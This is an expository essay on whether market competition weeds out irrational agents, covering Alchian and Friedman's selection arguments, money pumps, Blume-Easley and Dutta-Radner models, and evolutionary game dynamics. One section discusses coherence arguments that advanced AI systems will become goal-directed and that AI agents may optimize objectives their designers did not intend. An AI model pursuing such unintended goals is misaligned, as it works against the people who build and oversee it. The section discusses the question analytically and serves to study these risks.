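# Does competition weed out irrational agents? As-if rationality, market selection and the limits of arbitrage

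## What it would mean for competition to select rational agents

Economists usually describe buyers, firms and investors as if each picked the best option available. Few economists think people really decide that way, and a common defense of the description appeals to competition. Firms that choose badly lose money and close, and traders who misjudge the odds lose their stakes to traders who judge them better. According to this defense, those who remain after enough time will act much like perfect choosers, so a theory of perfect choosers will predict their behavior well however they actually make decisions. Economists call such behavior as-if rational. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) gave the argument an evolutionary form, and Milton Friedman made it famous three years later.

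The defense is needed because people often don't choose well. Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, listed experiments in which people rank options inconsistently, see patterns in random data and update probabilities incorrectly. He judged that practice and stronger incentives usually reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. That leaves open how much of the remaining error competition can remove, and how.

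### Coherence and expected utility

"Rational" could mean many things: sound reasoning, success, biological fitness. Economists mostly mean coherence. An agent is coherent when a single consistent set of preferences and probabilities could produce all of its choices. The usual model of such an agent is the expected-utility maximizer. Give every possible outcome o a number u(o), its utility, which measures how much the agent wants it, and let p(o) be the probability of that outcome under option X. The expected utility of X is then

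EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o),

the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, and the agent picks the option with the highest average. Suppose a farmer can plant wheat for a sure utility of 50, or grapes for a 40 percent chance of 100 and a 60 percent chance of 20. Grapes come to 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52, so the farmer plants grapes.

An agent can fit the model without doing this sum if its preferences obey four conditions, which the philosophical study *Money-Pump Arguments* sets out for options with finitely many outcomes. The agent can rank any two options (completeness). If it ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C (transitivity). Mixing each of two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change how the agent ranks them (independence). Roughly, no outcome is so good or so bad that even a minute chance of it outweighs everything else (continuity).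 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness.

An agent is coherent if its choices fit together, even if its beliefs about the world are wrong. A gambler who believes that a fair coin lands heads nine times in ten, and bets accordingly, is coherent but will steadily lose money to anyone who knows the coin is fair. *The roots of rationality*, a review by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues that spans economics, psychology and biology, distinguishes coherent judgments from accurate ones and notes that the two are only loosely linked. The distinction matters for finance because the usual selection claim there, the market selection hypothesis, is that markets shift wealth to agents with accurate beliefs and remove the others.

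### The money pump

The classic argument that incoherent preferences cost an agent money uses a sequence of trades. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a fee of 1 to swap what it holds for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A plus the fee, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers B for C, and then A for B, at the same fee each time, and the agent accepts both. It now holds A again, is 3 poorer, and would make the same trades again.

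A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that together leave it with a sure loss. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a dean who charges a new professor $20 for each swap among three contracts. After three swaps, the professor has the original contract back and is $60 poorer. The pump works only if the agent prefers each new contract strongly enough to pay the fee, but an agent that would pay nothing to get what it prefers hardly has a preference.

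An agent that looks ahead can escape this version. It can foresee that if it ever holds B it will pay to get A, so accepting the second trade would leave it with A and a total bill of 3. Since it prefers C to A, it stops after the first trade, having paid 1 for C.

A better-designed pump works even if the agent looks ahead. Suppose the trader announces all the offers at the start. The agent may pay 1 now and keep A for good. If it refuses, it will get one chance to swap A for B for free. If it refuses that too, it will get one chance to swap A for C for free. The agent reasons backward. At the last offer it would take C, since it prefers C to A. Refusing B therefore means getting C, and since it prefers B to C, it would take B. Refusing to pay therefore means getting B, and it prefers A, even at a cost of 1, to B. So, because its preferences are cyclic, it pays for something it could have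 kept for free by turning down every offer.

Such a sequence is a dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do. The victim of the first pump, who ends with A and 3 less, would have done better by refusing all three trades. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* uses a slightly weaker definition, under which the alternative never does worse and does strictly better in at least one situation. Coherence arguments start from the premise that an agent avoids all such losses and conclude that it maximizes expected utility. They show that an agent without this coherence is vulnerable, but nobody in a real market may be able to exploit it, because the intended victim can hang up the phone, as Conlisk pointed out.

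### Elimination, imitation and learning

Suppose that bad choices do cost money. The loss still has to change somebody's behavior, and there are several ways it might.

Elimination changes a population without changing the individuals in it. If bakeries that overprice close and the others stay open, the average bakery prices better even though no baker has learned anything. Bhui and colleagues give the conditions for natural selection in biology: individuals vary, offspring resemble parents, and different traits lead to different rates of survival and reproduction. For bakeries, this means they must differ in how they set prices. A bakery that prices well this year must mostly continue to do so, and must price the same way when it opens a second shop. Profit must also depend on pricing. If a bakery's survival depends on its rent instead, closures will select for cheap leases and leave pricing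 unchanged.

Even where all of that holds, a bakery only has to beat the bakeries that actually exist, so if every bakery in town sets prices badly, those that do it least badly survive. Competition is also much less likely to eliminate people than firms. Conlisk observed that a shopper who wastes money lives on at a lower standard of living. Over time, that shopper may gain less influence on prices than a thrifty one with the same income.

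Imitation spreads behavior without anyone having to exit the market. It requires that success be visible, that imitators copy what caused it, and that they copy it reasonably faithfully. Alchian thought many ordinary business practices, including conventional markups and accounting ratios, arose this way. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. An imperfect copy can even turn out better than the original. The weak point is identifying what caused the success. People study the firms that succeeded and never see the ones that did the same thing and failed, so they may copy a reckless gamble that happened to succeed.

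Learning takes place within one agent, which tries something, sees the result and adjusts. Conlisk listed what helps: rewards, repeated practice, deliberation that takes little effort at each attempt, good feedback, stable circumstances and a simple context. A baker who decides every morning how many loaves to make has nearly all of these, and by evening knows whether the bread sold out or some was left over. A young worker planning for retirement has almost none. The worker gets one attempt and sees the result decades later, when the world has changed. Psychologists call the baker's situation a kind environment and the worker's a wicked one. In a wicked environment, experience can mislead as well as fail to teach. For instance, an early bad result can put someone off an option for good, so they never make the later trials that would have corrected the impression.

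Trial and error has another limit, even when feedback is clear. Alchian compared the learner to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. If it always moves upward, it reaches the top of some rock, but it might have to go down first to reach the top of the mound. Similarly, a firm that keeps only the changes that raise this month's profit can miss a more profitable strategy that would lower profit at first.

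These routes produce different kinds of survivors. If competition works only by eliminating firms, each survivor still does what it always did, and if conditions change, elimination has to start again and more firms fail. A firm that learns may adjust, at least to conditions like those it has already met. Two industries that look equally efficient could therefore respond quite differently to the same shock.

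### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Competition makes markets rational" can be a claim about outcomes, behavior or inner workings. The claim about outcomes is that prices and quantities are what they would be if everyone were rational. The claim about behavior is that the agents who survive choose as an expected-utility maximizer would. The claim about inner workings is that the survivors represent goals and probabilities and choose by using them to compare options. People often cite evidence of rational-looking outcomes to support conclusions about behavior, and evidence about behavior to support conclusions about inner workings, but neither inference is safe.

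If shoppers with $12 each divide their money between bread and cheese at random, with every split equally likely, they spend an average of $6 on bread. The average shopper therefore buys six loaves at $1 each but only three at $2. Demand for bread falls when its price rises, as the textbook predicts, even though no shopper has any preference about bread. The fall results from the limit on spending, a point Bhui and colleagues make about budget constraints in general. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, reported a more striking case, an auction in which programs that bid at random still realized nearly all the possible gains from trade.

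The inference also fails in the other direction, because rational consumers do not guarantee an orderly market. The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem shows that the total demand of perfectly rational consumers can take almost any shape.

Suppose a grocer's customers buy 5 percent less for every 1 percent rise in price. In standard theory, the most profitable markup over cost is then 1/(5 − 1), or 25 percent. The grocer charges exactly that, having copied the figure from an uncle, while neighbors with other markups have gone out of business. To an observer, the grocer would look like a profit maximizer. Then a supermarket opens nearby, and customers start buying 11 percent less for every 1 percent rise. The best markup drops to 1/(11 − 1), or 10 percent, but the grocer still charges 25 percent. The old markup had maximized profit, though the grocer had not chosen it for that reason.

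Some economists use expected utility purely as a predictive theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that such a theory may get choices right without modeling the psychology behind them. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat a preference as a judgment that explains choices, so they would not count the uncle's markup as evidence that the grocer prefers anything in particular.

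Another problem is that the claim about behavior becomes empty if utility can depend on anything. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) notes that for any history of actions, some utility function gives that exact history the highest score. Even the victim of the money pump counts as coherent if we suppose that it values the cycle of trades itself. To make a testable claim, an economist has to specify in advance what the agent is supposed to care about, such as money or goods, and then check whether its choices are coherent in those terms.

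### What a rational-looking market would do

The claim about outcomes covers two different results. One is allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that a market realizes. Suppose two buyers value a good at 10 and 8, and three sellers can supply one unit each at costs of 3, 5 and 9. The gain is largest when the two sellers with the lowest costs supply the two buyers, which yields (10 + 8) − (3 + 5) = 10. If the seller with a cost of 9 sells instead of the one with a cost of 5, the gain is only 6, and allocative efficiency is 60 percent.

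Informational efficiency is the degree to which prices reflect what is known about value. A ticket that pays 100 if it rains tomorrow should cost about 70 when a reliable public forecast gives a 70 percent chance of rain. If it trades at 40, the market is informationally inefficient, even if trading is smooth. Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, whereas most disputes about stock markets are about informational efficiency, and a good score on one is no evidence about the other.

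Arbitrage, which is supposed to keep prices right, means buying an asset where it is cheap and selling the same or a similar one where it is expensive. If a share costs 100 in London and 103 in New York, a trader can buy in London, sell in New York and keep 3, less expenses. Buying raises the London price and selling lowers the New York price, which closes the gap. The trade resembles a money pump that exploits two inconsistent prices. How well it corrects mistakes in prices depends on how cheaply and safely traders can carry it out.

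### Why AI researchers consult this record

Some AI researchers have argued that advanced systems will tend to become goal-directed, consistently doing whatever makes the outcomes they favor more likely, because incoherent systems lose things they value. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) traces this argument and defends a version of it against Shah. It is hard to know how strong this pressure is. According to AI Impacts, a system will make itself more coherent to avoid losses only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to make the problem a priority, is motivated by the prospect of that loss, and can change its own preferences. An outsider, such as its developer, could make the change instead.

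Markets are a long-studied case of competition acting on imperfect decision-makers, whose losses can be measured. Many AI agents will also work in markets. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect market forces to drive the design and deployment of such agents. They warn that even an agent built to optimize may optimize something its designers did not intend.

Tests on current language models have not settled how coherent they are. Results vary with the prompt, the model, the version and the subject matter, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that when a model must answer with a single token (roughly, one word or symbol), its selection rule has exactly the form of a standard economic model of choice, so an economist can read off a utility for each option from the language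 model's raw scores. This equivalence is mathematical, so it would hold whether the language model pursued a goal or had merely picked up the habits of people who do.

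## The argument that surviving firms behave as if they maximize

In the 1940s, economists argued about whether businesses choose output and prices the way textbooks describe. In the textbook, a firm maximizes profit by expanding until one more unit would cost as much to make as it would bring in. Richard Lester rejected this theory on the grounds that businessmen don't think in these terms, and Fritz Machlup defended it by replying that they do. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, reports that Alchian found both positions irrelevant. Alchian thought economists should ask which firms survive, and a firm can survive without its owner understanding why.

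### Alchian on luck and survival

Alchian was then working for RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force. There he tested the equations that airplane makers used to forecast labor requirements and found that, for a run of 1,000 planes, the forecasts were off by 25 percent on average. Levallois traces Alchian's interest in uncertainty to this work.

Suppose a toy maker can produce a doll that will earn $30,000 or $50,000, or a robot that will lose $40,000 or earn $200,000, with even odds in each case. The robot is more profitable than the doll only if it sells well, so nobody can say before the toys go on sale which one maximizes profit. Alchian, following the economist Gerhard Tintner, concluded that a firm cannot use "maximize profit" to choose between actions whose possible results overlap. Choosing the robot for its higher average profit, $80,000 against $40,000, ignores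 the spread of the results, and a $40,000 loss might close the business.

Competition selects firms by the results they achieve. To survive, a firm has to make a profit, but not the largest possible one. Alchian compared competition to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. He added that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky rather than the careful.

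To show how much competition could do without any foresight, Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago by roads they pick at random. Only one road has gas stations, and before long the only cars still moving are on that road. Their drivers were lucky, though an observer might credit them with good planning. If the gas supplies move to another road, some of the stranded cars can start again, and the traffic shifts even though no driver has changed route. An economist who knows where the gas is can predict the traffic without knowing how the drivers think.

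Long survival does not prove skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. Alchian wrote that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so after a thousand. (The standard formula gives slightly fewer, about 80 and 8.) A pair's chance of still playing falls only with the square root of the number of tosses, so a game a hundred times as long still leaves a tenth as many pairs. A firm that has lasted a century may therefore have survived by luck. To tell luck from skill, one would need to know how many firms started out with it and how large and risky their bets were.

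Alchian thought that real businesses use imitation and trial and error rather than acting at random, but he doubted that trial and error would lead a firm to the best policy. He compared the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper, which can get stuck on top of one rock when another is higher. Conditions also change between attempts, so a firm can't tell whether its new policy did better than the old one would have, only whether it is still in business.

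### Friedman's leaves and billiard players

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, argued more broadly that economists should test a theory by its predictions, and that its assumptions can be false as descriptions without harming it. One of his examples was the leaves on a tree. If we assume that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as it can get, given where its neighbors are, and can move there at once, we will correctly predict more leaves on the south side of the tree, and less of a difference if the tree stands on the northern slope of a hill. Leaves don't seek anything, but they grow where there is sun, which has the same result.

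His other example was an expert billiard player. We could predict the player's shots well by assuming that he calculates each one from the mathematics of angles and collisions. Nobody believes that he does, but we expect the predictions to work because a player who couldn't somehow get much the same results would not be an expert.

Friedman then made the same claim about firms, that they behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products and chose whatever brought the highest expected returns. The real cause of their behavior could be habit, chance or anything else. Firms whose behavior happens to match the maximizing choice prosper and expand, while the rest lose resources and need money from outside to keep going. Given this natural selection, he wrote, economists can accept the hypothesis because it "summarizes appropriately the conditions for survival." He saw little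 use in testing it by asking businessmen how they decide, and compared that to testing theories of longevity by asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long.

The leaf analogy involves selection, since leaves in the shade grow less, whereas the billiard player learns from thousands of shots, each with an immediate result. A firm deciding whether to build a factory has had nothing like that practice, so the billiard example supports the hypothesis only for decisions that a firm makes often and can quickly check.

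Friedman gave less weight to selection than to the many applications in which the hypothesis had not failed, though he admitted that this record was hard to document. He also counted the lack of a widely accepted alternative as evidence for the hypothesis. This evidence is weak, since economists might keep using a mediocre theory until someone offers a better one.

### Where Alchian and Friedman part

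Later economists often spoke of an "Alchian thesis," that natural selection produces profit-maximizing firms. Kay (1995) argues in *Alchian and 'the Alchian thesis'* that Alchian carefully rejected this thesis, and that economists came to credit him with it because they accepted Friedman's reading of his paper. Levallois thinks the two men were closer than this, and that Alchian expected an industry to eventually fill with maximizing firms, much as the random motion of molecules in a gas produces a steady temperature.

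Alchian's text gives some support to both. He wrote that selection may push the surviving firms toward an optimum that none of them can know. But in his conclusion he warned that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in arguing that firms will converge on what they would have done with perfect foresight. He said that success is selected from the things firms actually try. Kay has the better case, since saying that firms tend toward the optimum is a much weaker claim than saying that they reach it.

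Friedman had refereed Alchian's paper for the journal that published it. In his notes he agreed that a firm can't deliberately maximize profit in advance, so he wrote of expected returns, an average over the possible results, which a firm can at least try to maximize. But whether the firm stays in business depends on the money it actually takes in.

### Five premises

Friedman did not spell out the steps from selection to maximization. For the argument to work, all of these have to hold:

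1. Firms differ in how they behave, and some behave almost optimally.
2. Each firm keeps behaving the same way.
3. The closer a firm's behavior is to the optimum, the more it earns.
4. Firms that earn more expand, and firms that lose money shrink or close.
5. Conditions stay the same long enough for the better firms to take over.

Chance alone is unlikely to produce enough variety for some firm to get many decisions right. Alchian noted that if enough people bet at random, someone will pick the winner in all eight races at a track. But with ten horses in each race, there are 100 million possible combinations. A firm choosing at random among ten options for each of eight unrelated decisions has the same odds of getting them all right, and no industry has 100 million firms.

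If firms' behavior is a matter of chance, as Friedman allowed it could be, it will not persist. Suppose 100 bakeries each toss a coin every January to choose between a good recipe and a bad one, and those that choose the bad one close. About 50 remain, but about half of them will choose the bad recipe the next January, so the survivors are no better than the bakeries that closed. Levallois notes that Alchian never made clear what would keep a firm's behavior constant, a gap that Edith Penrose and Sidney Winter both criticized. Winter and Richard Nelson later built models in which firms start out with fixed decision rules, including rules for when to change them.

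Higher profit may also not reflect better decisions when firms are large enough to affect each other's prices. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm can then gain by "spiteful" behavior, which lowers its own profit but lowers its maximizing rivals' profits more. Suppose two firms with no production costs sell the same good, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity. If each sells 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16, the most it can earn given what the other sells. If one sells 5 instead, the price falls to 3. That firm earns 15 and its rival only 12, so the maximizer closes if the less profitable firm is the one that has to.

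Whether profitable firms expand depends on what their owners do with the profits. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, modeled firms that can grow only by reinvesting their earnings. A firm's survival depends on its return multiplied by its owner's patience, meaning the weight the owner puts on next year's consumption relative to this year's. Suppose one firm turns each dollar into $1.10 and its owner's weight is 0.90, for a product of 0.99. Another turns each dollar into $1.06, but its owner's weight is 0.96, for a product of about 1.02. If these figures persist, the less profitable firm takes over, because the owner of the more profitable one spends too much of the earnings. Among equally patient owners, a maximizer whose returns are consistently higher drives out the others.

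Even then, market conditions may keep changing, because successful firms alter them as they grow. If firms that make oak furniture earn the most, they expand, the price of oak furniture falls, and pine may become more profitable. Nelson and Winter had warned that the ranking of decision rules by profit could depend on market conditions. Blume and Easley found that when prices respond strongly enough to output, the market can cycle forever or move irregularly without settling down. The economy can then produce less than its resources allow even though every surviving firm maximizes profit, so showing that survivors maximize does not show that the outcome is efficient.

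### When maximizing profit leads to failure

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached a more surprising result. In their model, a firm's earnings vary randomly around an average, and its owner decides how much to pay out and when. Its capital at time t is

Y(t) = y + X(t) − W(t),

where y is the capital it starts with, X(t) is everything it has earned so far, and W(t) is everything it has paid out. The firm fails when its capital reaches zero. Profit means the expected total of all payouts before failure, with later payouts discounted at the interest rate. Dutta and Radner count payouts rather than earnings because a firm that maximized discounted earnings would never pay its investors anything.

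Each dollar kept in the firm helps protect it against bankruptcy, but each additional dollar protects it less. At some level of capital, b*, a dollar kept is worth as much as a dollar paid out. The profit-maximizing policy is to pay out nothing while capital is below b* and to pay out any capital above b*. The firm's capital therefore never exceeds b*, and a long enough run of losses eventually wipes it out.

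For a rough estimate, suppose that half of all quarters are bad, independently of one another, and that five bad quarters in a row would bankrupt a firm with capital of b*. Any five consecutive quarters then have a 1 in 32 chance of bankrupting it. Since 125 years contain 100 separate five-quarter periods, its chance of lasting that long is at most (31/32)^100, or about 4 percent.

Now take a firm that pays out a steady amount w each year, less than its average earnings m. If s is the variance of its yearly earnings, its chance of never failing is

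1 − exp[−2(m − w)y/s].

This comes to about 92 percent for a firm with average earnings of $10 million, a standard deviation of $20 million (so s = 400), starting capital of $100 million and payouts of $5 million. Such a firm tends to accumulate capital as it ages, so a run of losses that would have ruined it early on does little harm later.

The maximizing owner makes no mistake in taking money now, because that owner prefers it to a firm that lasts forever. Selection in this model favors firms with a different goal, not firms that pursue the same goal more competently.

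A sufficiently productive firm can attract investors without maximizing. Suppose investors require payouts worth $1.20 today for each dollar they put in, and a firm could deliver $1.50. Its owner can pay them $1.20 and leave the rest in the firm as a reserve. Only a firm that can barely meet the required return has to maximize to get funding. If new firms keep arriving, and some of each year's arrivals never fail, the number of permanent survivors grows without limit while the number of maximizers levels off, so the maximizers' share of firms shrinks to zero over time.

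Firms that survive permanently could take a very long time to become as numerous as maximizing firms. If ten maximizing firms start each year and last 50 years on average, about 500 will be operating at any time. If only one permanent survivor starts each year, reaching that number takes 500 years. Dutta and Radner also acknowledge that the threat of a takeover could stop managers from piling up cash. They find that selection does favor maximizers if others can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, since investors would then have no reason to fund anyone else.

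Dutta and Radner's result differs from Blume and Easley's mainly because of risk. Blume and Easley's firms face no random losses, so a higher return means faster growth. In Dutta and Radner's model, bad luck can bankrupt a firm, and the money it has paid out can no longer absorb losses.

### Predicting the population instead of the firm

Defenders of the selection argument can accept much of this. They reply that economists need to predict how an industry will respond to a change, such as a tax or a rise in wages, and seldom need to know whether a given firm maximizes. Selection can produce the response that maximization predicts even if no firm adjusts.

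Alchian used higher wages as his example. Suppose a hand laundry uses 100 hours of labor and $500 of equipment a week, while a mechanized one does the same work with 50 hours and $1,100 of equipment. Each takes in $1,900. At a wage of $10 an hour, the hand laundry's costs are $1,500 and the mechanized laundry's are $1,600, so both make money. At $15, the hand laundry's costs rise to $2,000 and it loses $100 a week, while the mechanized laundry's rise to $1,850 and it still makes $50. The hand laundries close, so the industry uses less labor per load, as the textbook predicts, even though a survey would have found that no owner had changed production methods.

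This is the strongest version of the argument because it assumes only that some laundries are better suited to the new wage than others, even if none is at the optimum. It predicts the direction of the change but not its size, and the change can happen only as fast as some firms close and others expand.

Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, extend Alchian's reasoning. They suggest that apparent defects of profitable firms, such as conservatism and heavy bureaucracy, may restrain their employees' biases, and they treat the persistence of these defects as strong evidence that the defects help. But persistence is good evidence only if competition would have removed a useless bureaucracy by now. A bureaucratic firm might also survive because its rivals are worse or because it has a large cash reserve.

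The economist Tjalling Koopmans raised a different objection, which Blume and Easley quote with approval. He argued that economists who believe in profit maximization because of selection should build their theories on selection itself. Friedman's own discussion of leaves supports the same conclusion. He preferred the explanation that leaves grow where there is sun over the explanation that they seek sunlight, because the former belongs to a more general theory with more testable implications.

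The two theories lead to different predictions. Suppose every laundry in town works by hand when the wage rises to $15. If the owners maximize, they will buy machines. If the industry changes only by selection, there are no mechanized laundries to replace the hand laundries, so some will close and the rest will raise their prices and keep washing by hand.

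## Whether evolutionary game dynamics eliminate dominated strategies

Evolutionary game theory turns the verbal argument about selection into equations, so theorists can prove what selection would do. In the usual model, members of a large population are randomly matched to play a game. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common, and those with lower payoffs become rarer. Full optimization is a lot to expect from such a process, so many theorists ask only whether it removes dominated strategies. If competition leaves people playing dominated strategies, there is little reason to treat the survivors as if they were rational.

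### The replicator dynamic

The standard model is the replicator dynamic, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. Let xᵢ be the share of the population that uses strategy i, Fᵢ the average payoff of that strategy against the current population, and F̄ the average payoff of the whole population. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄).

A strategy's share of the population grows if it earns more than the average, even if another strategy earns more. Biologists read the payoffs as numbers of offspring. The same equation describes imitation if each agent occasionally meets another at random and, when the other earns more, switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs.

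Dividing by xᵢ gives the strategy's proportional growth rate, which is the rate of change of ln xᵢ. If we subtract the same expression for another strategy j, the population average cancels:

d/dt ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = Fᵢ − Fⱼ.

If i strictly dominates j, it earns more against every possible population. In a game with finitely many strategies, the payoff gap then never falls below some positive number ε. The log ratio of i's share to j's therefore rises by at least ε per unit of time, so j's share shrinks toward zero at least as fast as e^(−εt). This holds as long as some agents use i at the start.

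In one prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. When a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators average 3x and defectors average 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. Defectors are ahead by 1 + x, which is at least 1. If the population starts with 99 cooperators for every defector, the ratio at time 10 is at most 99 × e^(−10), or about 0.0045, so fewer than one agent in 200 still cooperates. Selection has nearly eliminated cooperation, the dominated strategy, and left everyone poorer, with the average payoff down from 2.99 to about 1.

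### What the theorems require

Ethan Akin proved the elimination result for the replicator dynamic in 1980. John Nachbar extended it in 1990 to all monotonic dynamics, in which strategies with higher payoffs always have higher proportional growth rates. Viossat's *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (2011) shows that one proof covers most of these results. The proof holds even if the population never converges, and however the opponents behave.

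A strategy that is dominated only by a mixture of others is harder to eliminate. Suppose umbrella stalls earn 3 in wet years and 1 in dry years, ice cream stalls earn the reverse, and newspaper stalls earn 1.9 every year. Neither umbrellas nor ice cream always beats newspapers, but an even mixture of the two earns 2 in any weather. Larry Samuelson and Jianbo Zhang showed in 1992 that a dynamic eliminates such strategies if mixtures with higher payoffs also have higher growth rates, as they do under the replicator dynamic. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, found a weaker condition that is sufficient and essentially necessary. If growth depends only on a strategy's own payoff, the condition requires each extra unit of payoff to add at least as much growth as the one before. If extra income instead adds less and less to a stall's growth, newspaper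 stalls can outgrow the other two.

The elimination theorems also depend on growth rising with payoff. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) studies a model that weights each payoff by the logarithm of the share of opponents who play the corresponding action. Since the logarithm of a share below one is negative, higher payoffs reduce growth, and the strictly dominant strategy dies out in every two-player game. This reversal comes entirely from the assumed link between payoff and growth, so the model gives no reason to think that real competition punishes good strategies.

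Elimination can proceed in rounds, because a strategy that was worth playing only against a dominated one may itself become dominated once that one is gone. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) uses such rounds to bound the prices that can persist among learning programs that avoid dominated strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, one round leaves only defection, but rock-paper-scissors has no dominated strategies to eliminate. According to *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025), in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, the standard no-regret learning process, whose long-run average payoff matches that of the best fixed strategy, eliminates dominated strategies round by round and then keeps cycling among the rest.

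### When change comes in steps

The replicator dynamic changes shares continuously. The results can differ if shares change once a year instead, with each strategy's share multiplied by the ratio of its payoff to the average. Suppose that wet and dry years alternate. Over two years, umbrella and ice cream stalls each multiply by 3 × 1 = 3, while newspaper stalls multiply by 1.9 × 1.9 = 3.61. Newspaper stalls take over, even though an even mixture of umbrellas and ice cream earns more every year. In continuous time, growth over the two years would depend on the sum of the payoffs, which is 4 for umbrellas and 3.8 for newspapers, and newspaper stalls would die out.

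Dekel and Scotchmer (1992), in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, found that a population can create the necessary fluctuations itself, without an outside source such as weather. Their example adds a fourth strategy, D, to a version of rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a win earns 2.35, a tie 1 and a loss nothing. Against each of the original three strategies, D earns 1.1, while an even mixture of the three earns about 1.12. If D also earns less against itself than the other three earn against it, it is never the best reply to anything.

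D survives anyway. When it is rare, the shares of the other three strategies cycle in wider and wider swings, until almost everyone plays one or two of them. The average payoff is then at most about 1.09, so D does better than average and its share grows. Some other strategy always does better than D, but hardly anyone is playing it at that point. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that D dies out only if the other three start with exactly equal shares.

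Antonio Cabrales and Joel Sobel replied in the same year that the size of the steps matters. If we add 10 to every stall's growth factor, to represent business that carries over regardless of the weather, umbrellas multiply by 13 × 11 = 143 over two years and newspapers by 11.9 × 11.9, or about 141.6, so newspapers lose again. Viossat explains that, for any given game, small enough steps restore the continuous-time result. A dominated strategy therefore has a better chance of surviving this way if much of the population turns over at once.

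The result also depends on which strategies agents can pass on. A stall that sold both umbrellas and ice cream would earn 2 every year and multiply by 4 over two years, which beats newspapers even with yearly steps. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that if agents can inherit mixed strategies, and the population starts with all of them, strategies that are never a best reply disappear.

They also considered agents who inherit the rule of playing the best reply to last period's population. These agents need not drive out those who always play D, even though they seem more rational. In the game above, if nearly everyone follows the rule, they all switch together from one strategy to the next. Each switch is a good reply to what the others played last period, but the others have switched too, so they tie and earn 1, while a D player earns 1.1.

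### Refusals that cost almost nothing

One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. The elimination proof fails for weakly dominated strategies because the payoff gap can shrink to zero. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Accepting every offer weakly dominates refusing low ones, since a refusal only loses money. Traditional game theory therefore predicts that proposers will offer the smallest possible amount and responders will take it.

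Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, simulated the ultimatum game with a pie of 40 units. Proposers could offer from 1 to 40, and each responder had a minimum acceptable offer in the same range. Every strategy started with the same share of its population, and both populations then evolved under the replicator dynamic. The proposers ended up offering 9.

When a proposer offers between 5 and 8, a responder who would accept 5 earns more than one who insists on 9. At any other offer, the two earn the same. Early on, enough responders refuse offers between 5 and 8 to make them unprofitable, so proposers stop making them, and insisting on 9 no longer lowers a responder's earnings. Suppose the payoff gap between the two responders adds up to 0.4 in the first year and halves every year after that. The gap then totals only 0.8 over all time, so the ratio of their population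 shares levels off after changing by a factor of e^0.8, or about 2.2.

Stubborn responders can survive a steady trickle of low offers, but only if confusion keeps replenishing them fast enough. Gale and colleagues tested this by having a small fraction of agents mistake the game for another one and choose at random. When 1 percent of both populations did so, proposers settled on offering 7. When 1 percent of proposers but only 0.1 percent of responders were confused, the offer fell to 3, and with 0.01 percent of responders confused it fell to 1. Gale and colleagues argue that responders will in fact be more confused than proposers, because a mistake about offers that rarely come barely lowers their payoff.

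In the first of many experiments on the game, Werner Güth and colleagues (1982) found that proposers most often offered half. The simulated offer of 9 out of 40 is well above the traditional prediction but far below half. Gale and colleagues suggest that people bring habits to the laboratory from everyday bargaining, where power is more equal, and that these habits determine where learning starts.

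### The twin that survives

Strictly dominated strategies can survive even in continuous time. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, proved that every dynamic that meets four conditions fails to eliminate them in some games:

1. Continuity: small changes in payoffs or in the population's behavior change the speed and direction of adjustment only slightly.
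2. Positive correlation: whenever the population is changing, growth rates are positively correlated with payoffs.
3. Nash stationarity: the population comes to rest only at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain by switching alone.
4. Innovation: if the population is not in equilibrium and an unused strategy is the best reply, some agents start using it.

The replicator dynamic violates the last two conditions, since agents can't copy a strategy that nobody uses. The Smith dynamic meets all four. Under it, each agent occasionally picks a strategy at random from the full list and switches to it with a probability proportional to the gain in payoff.

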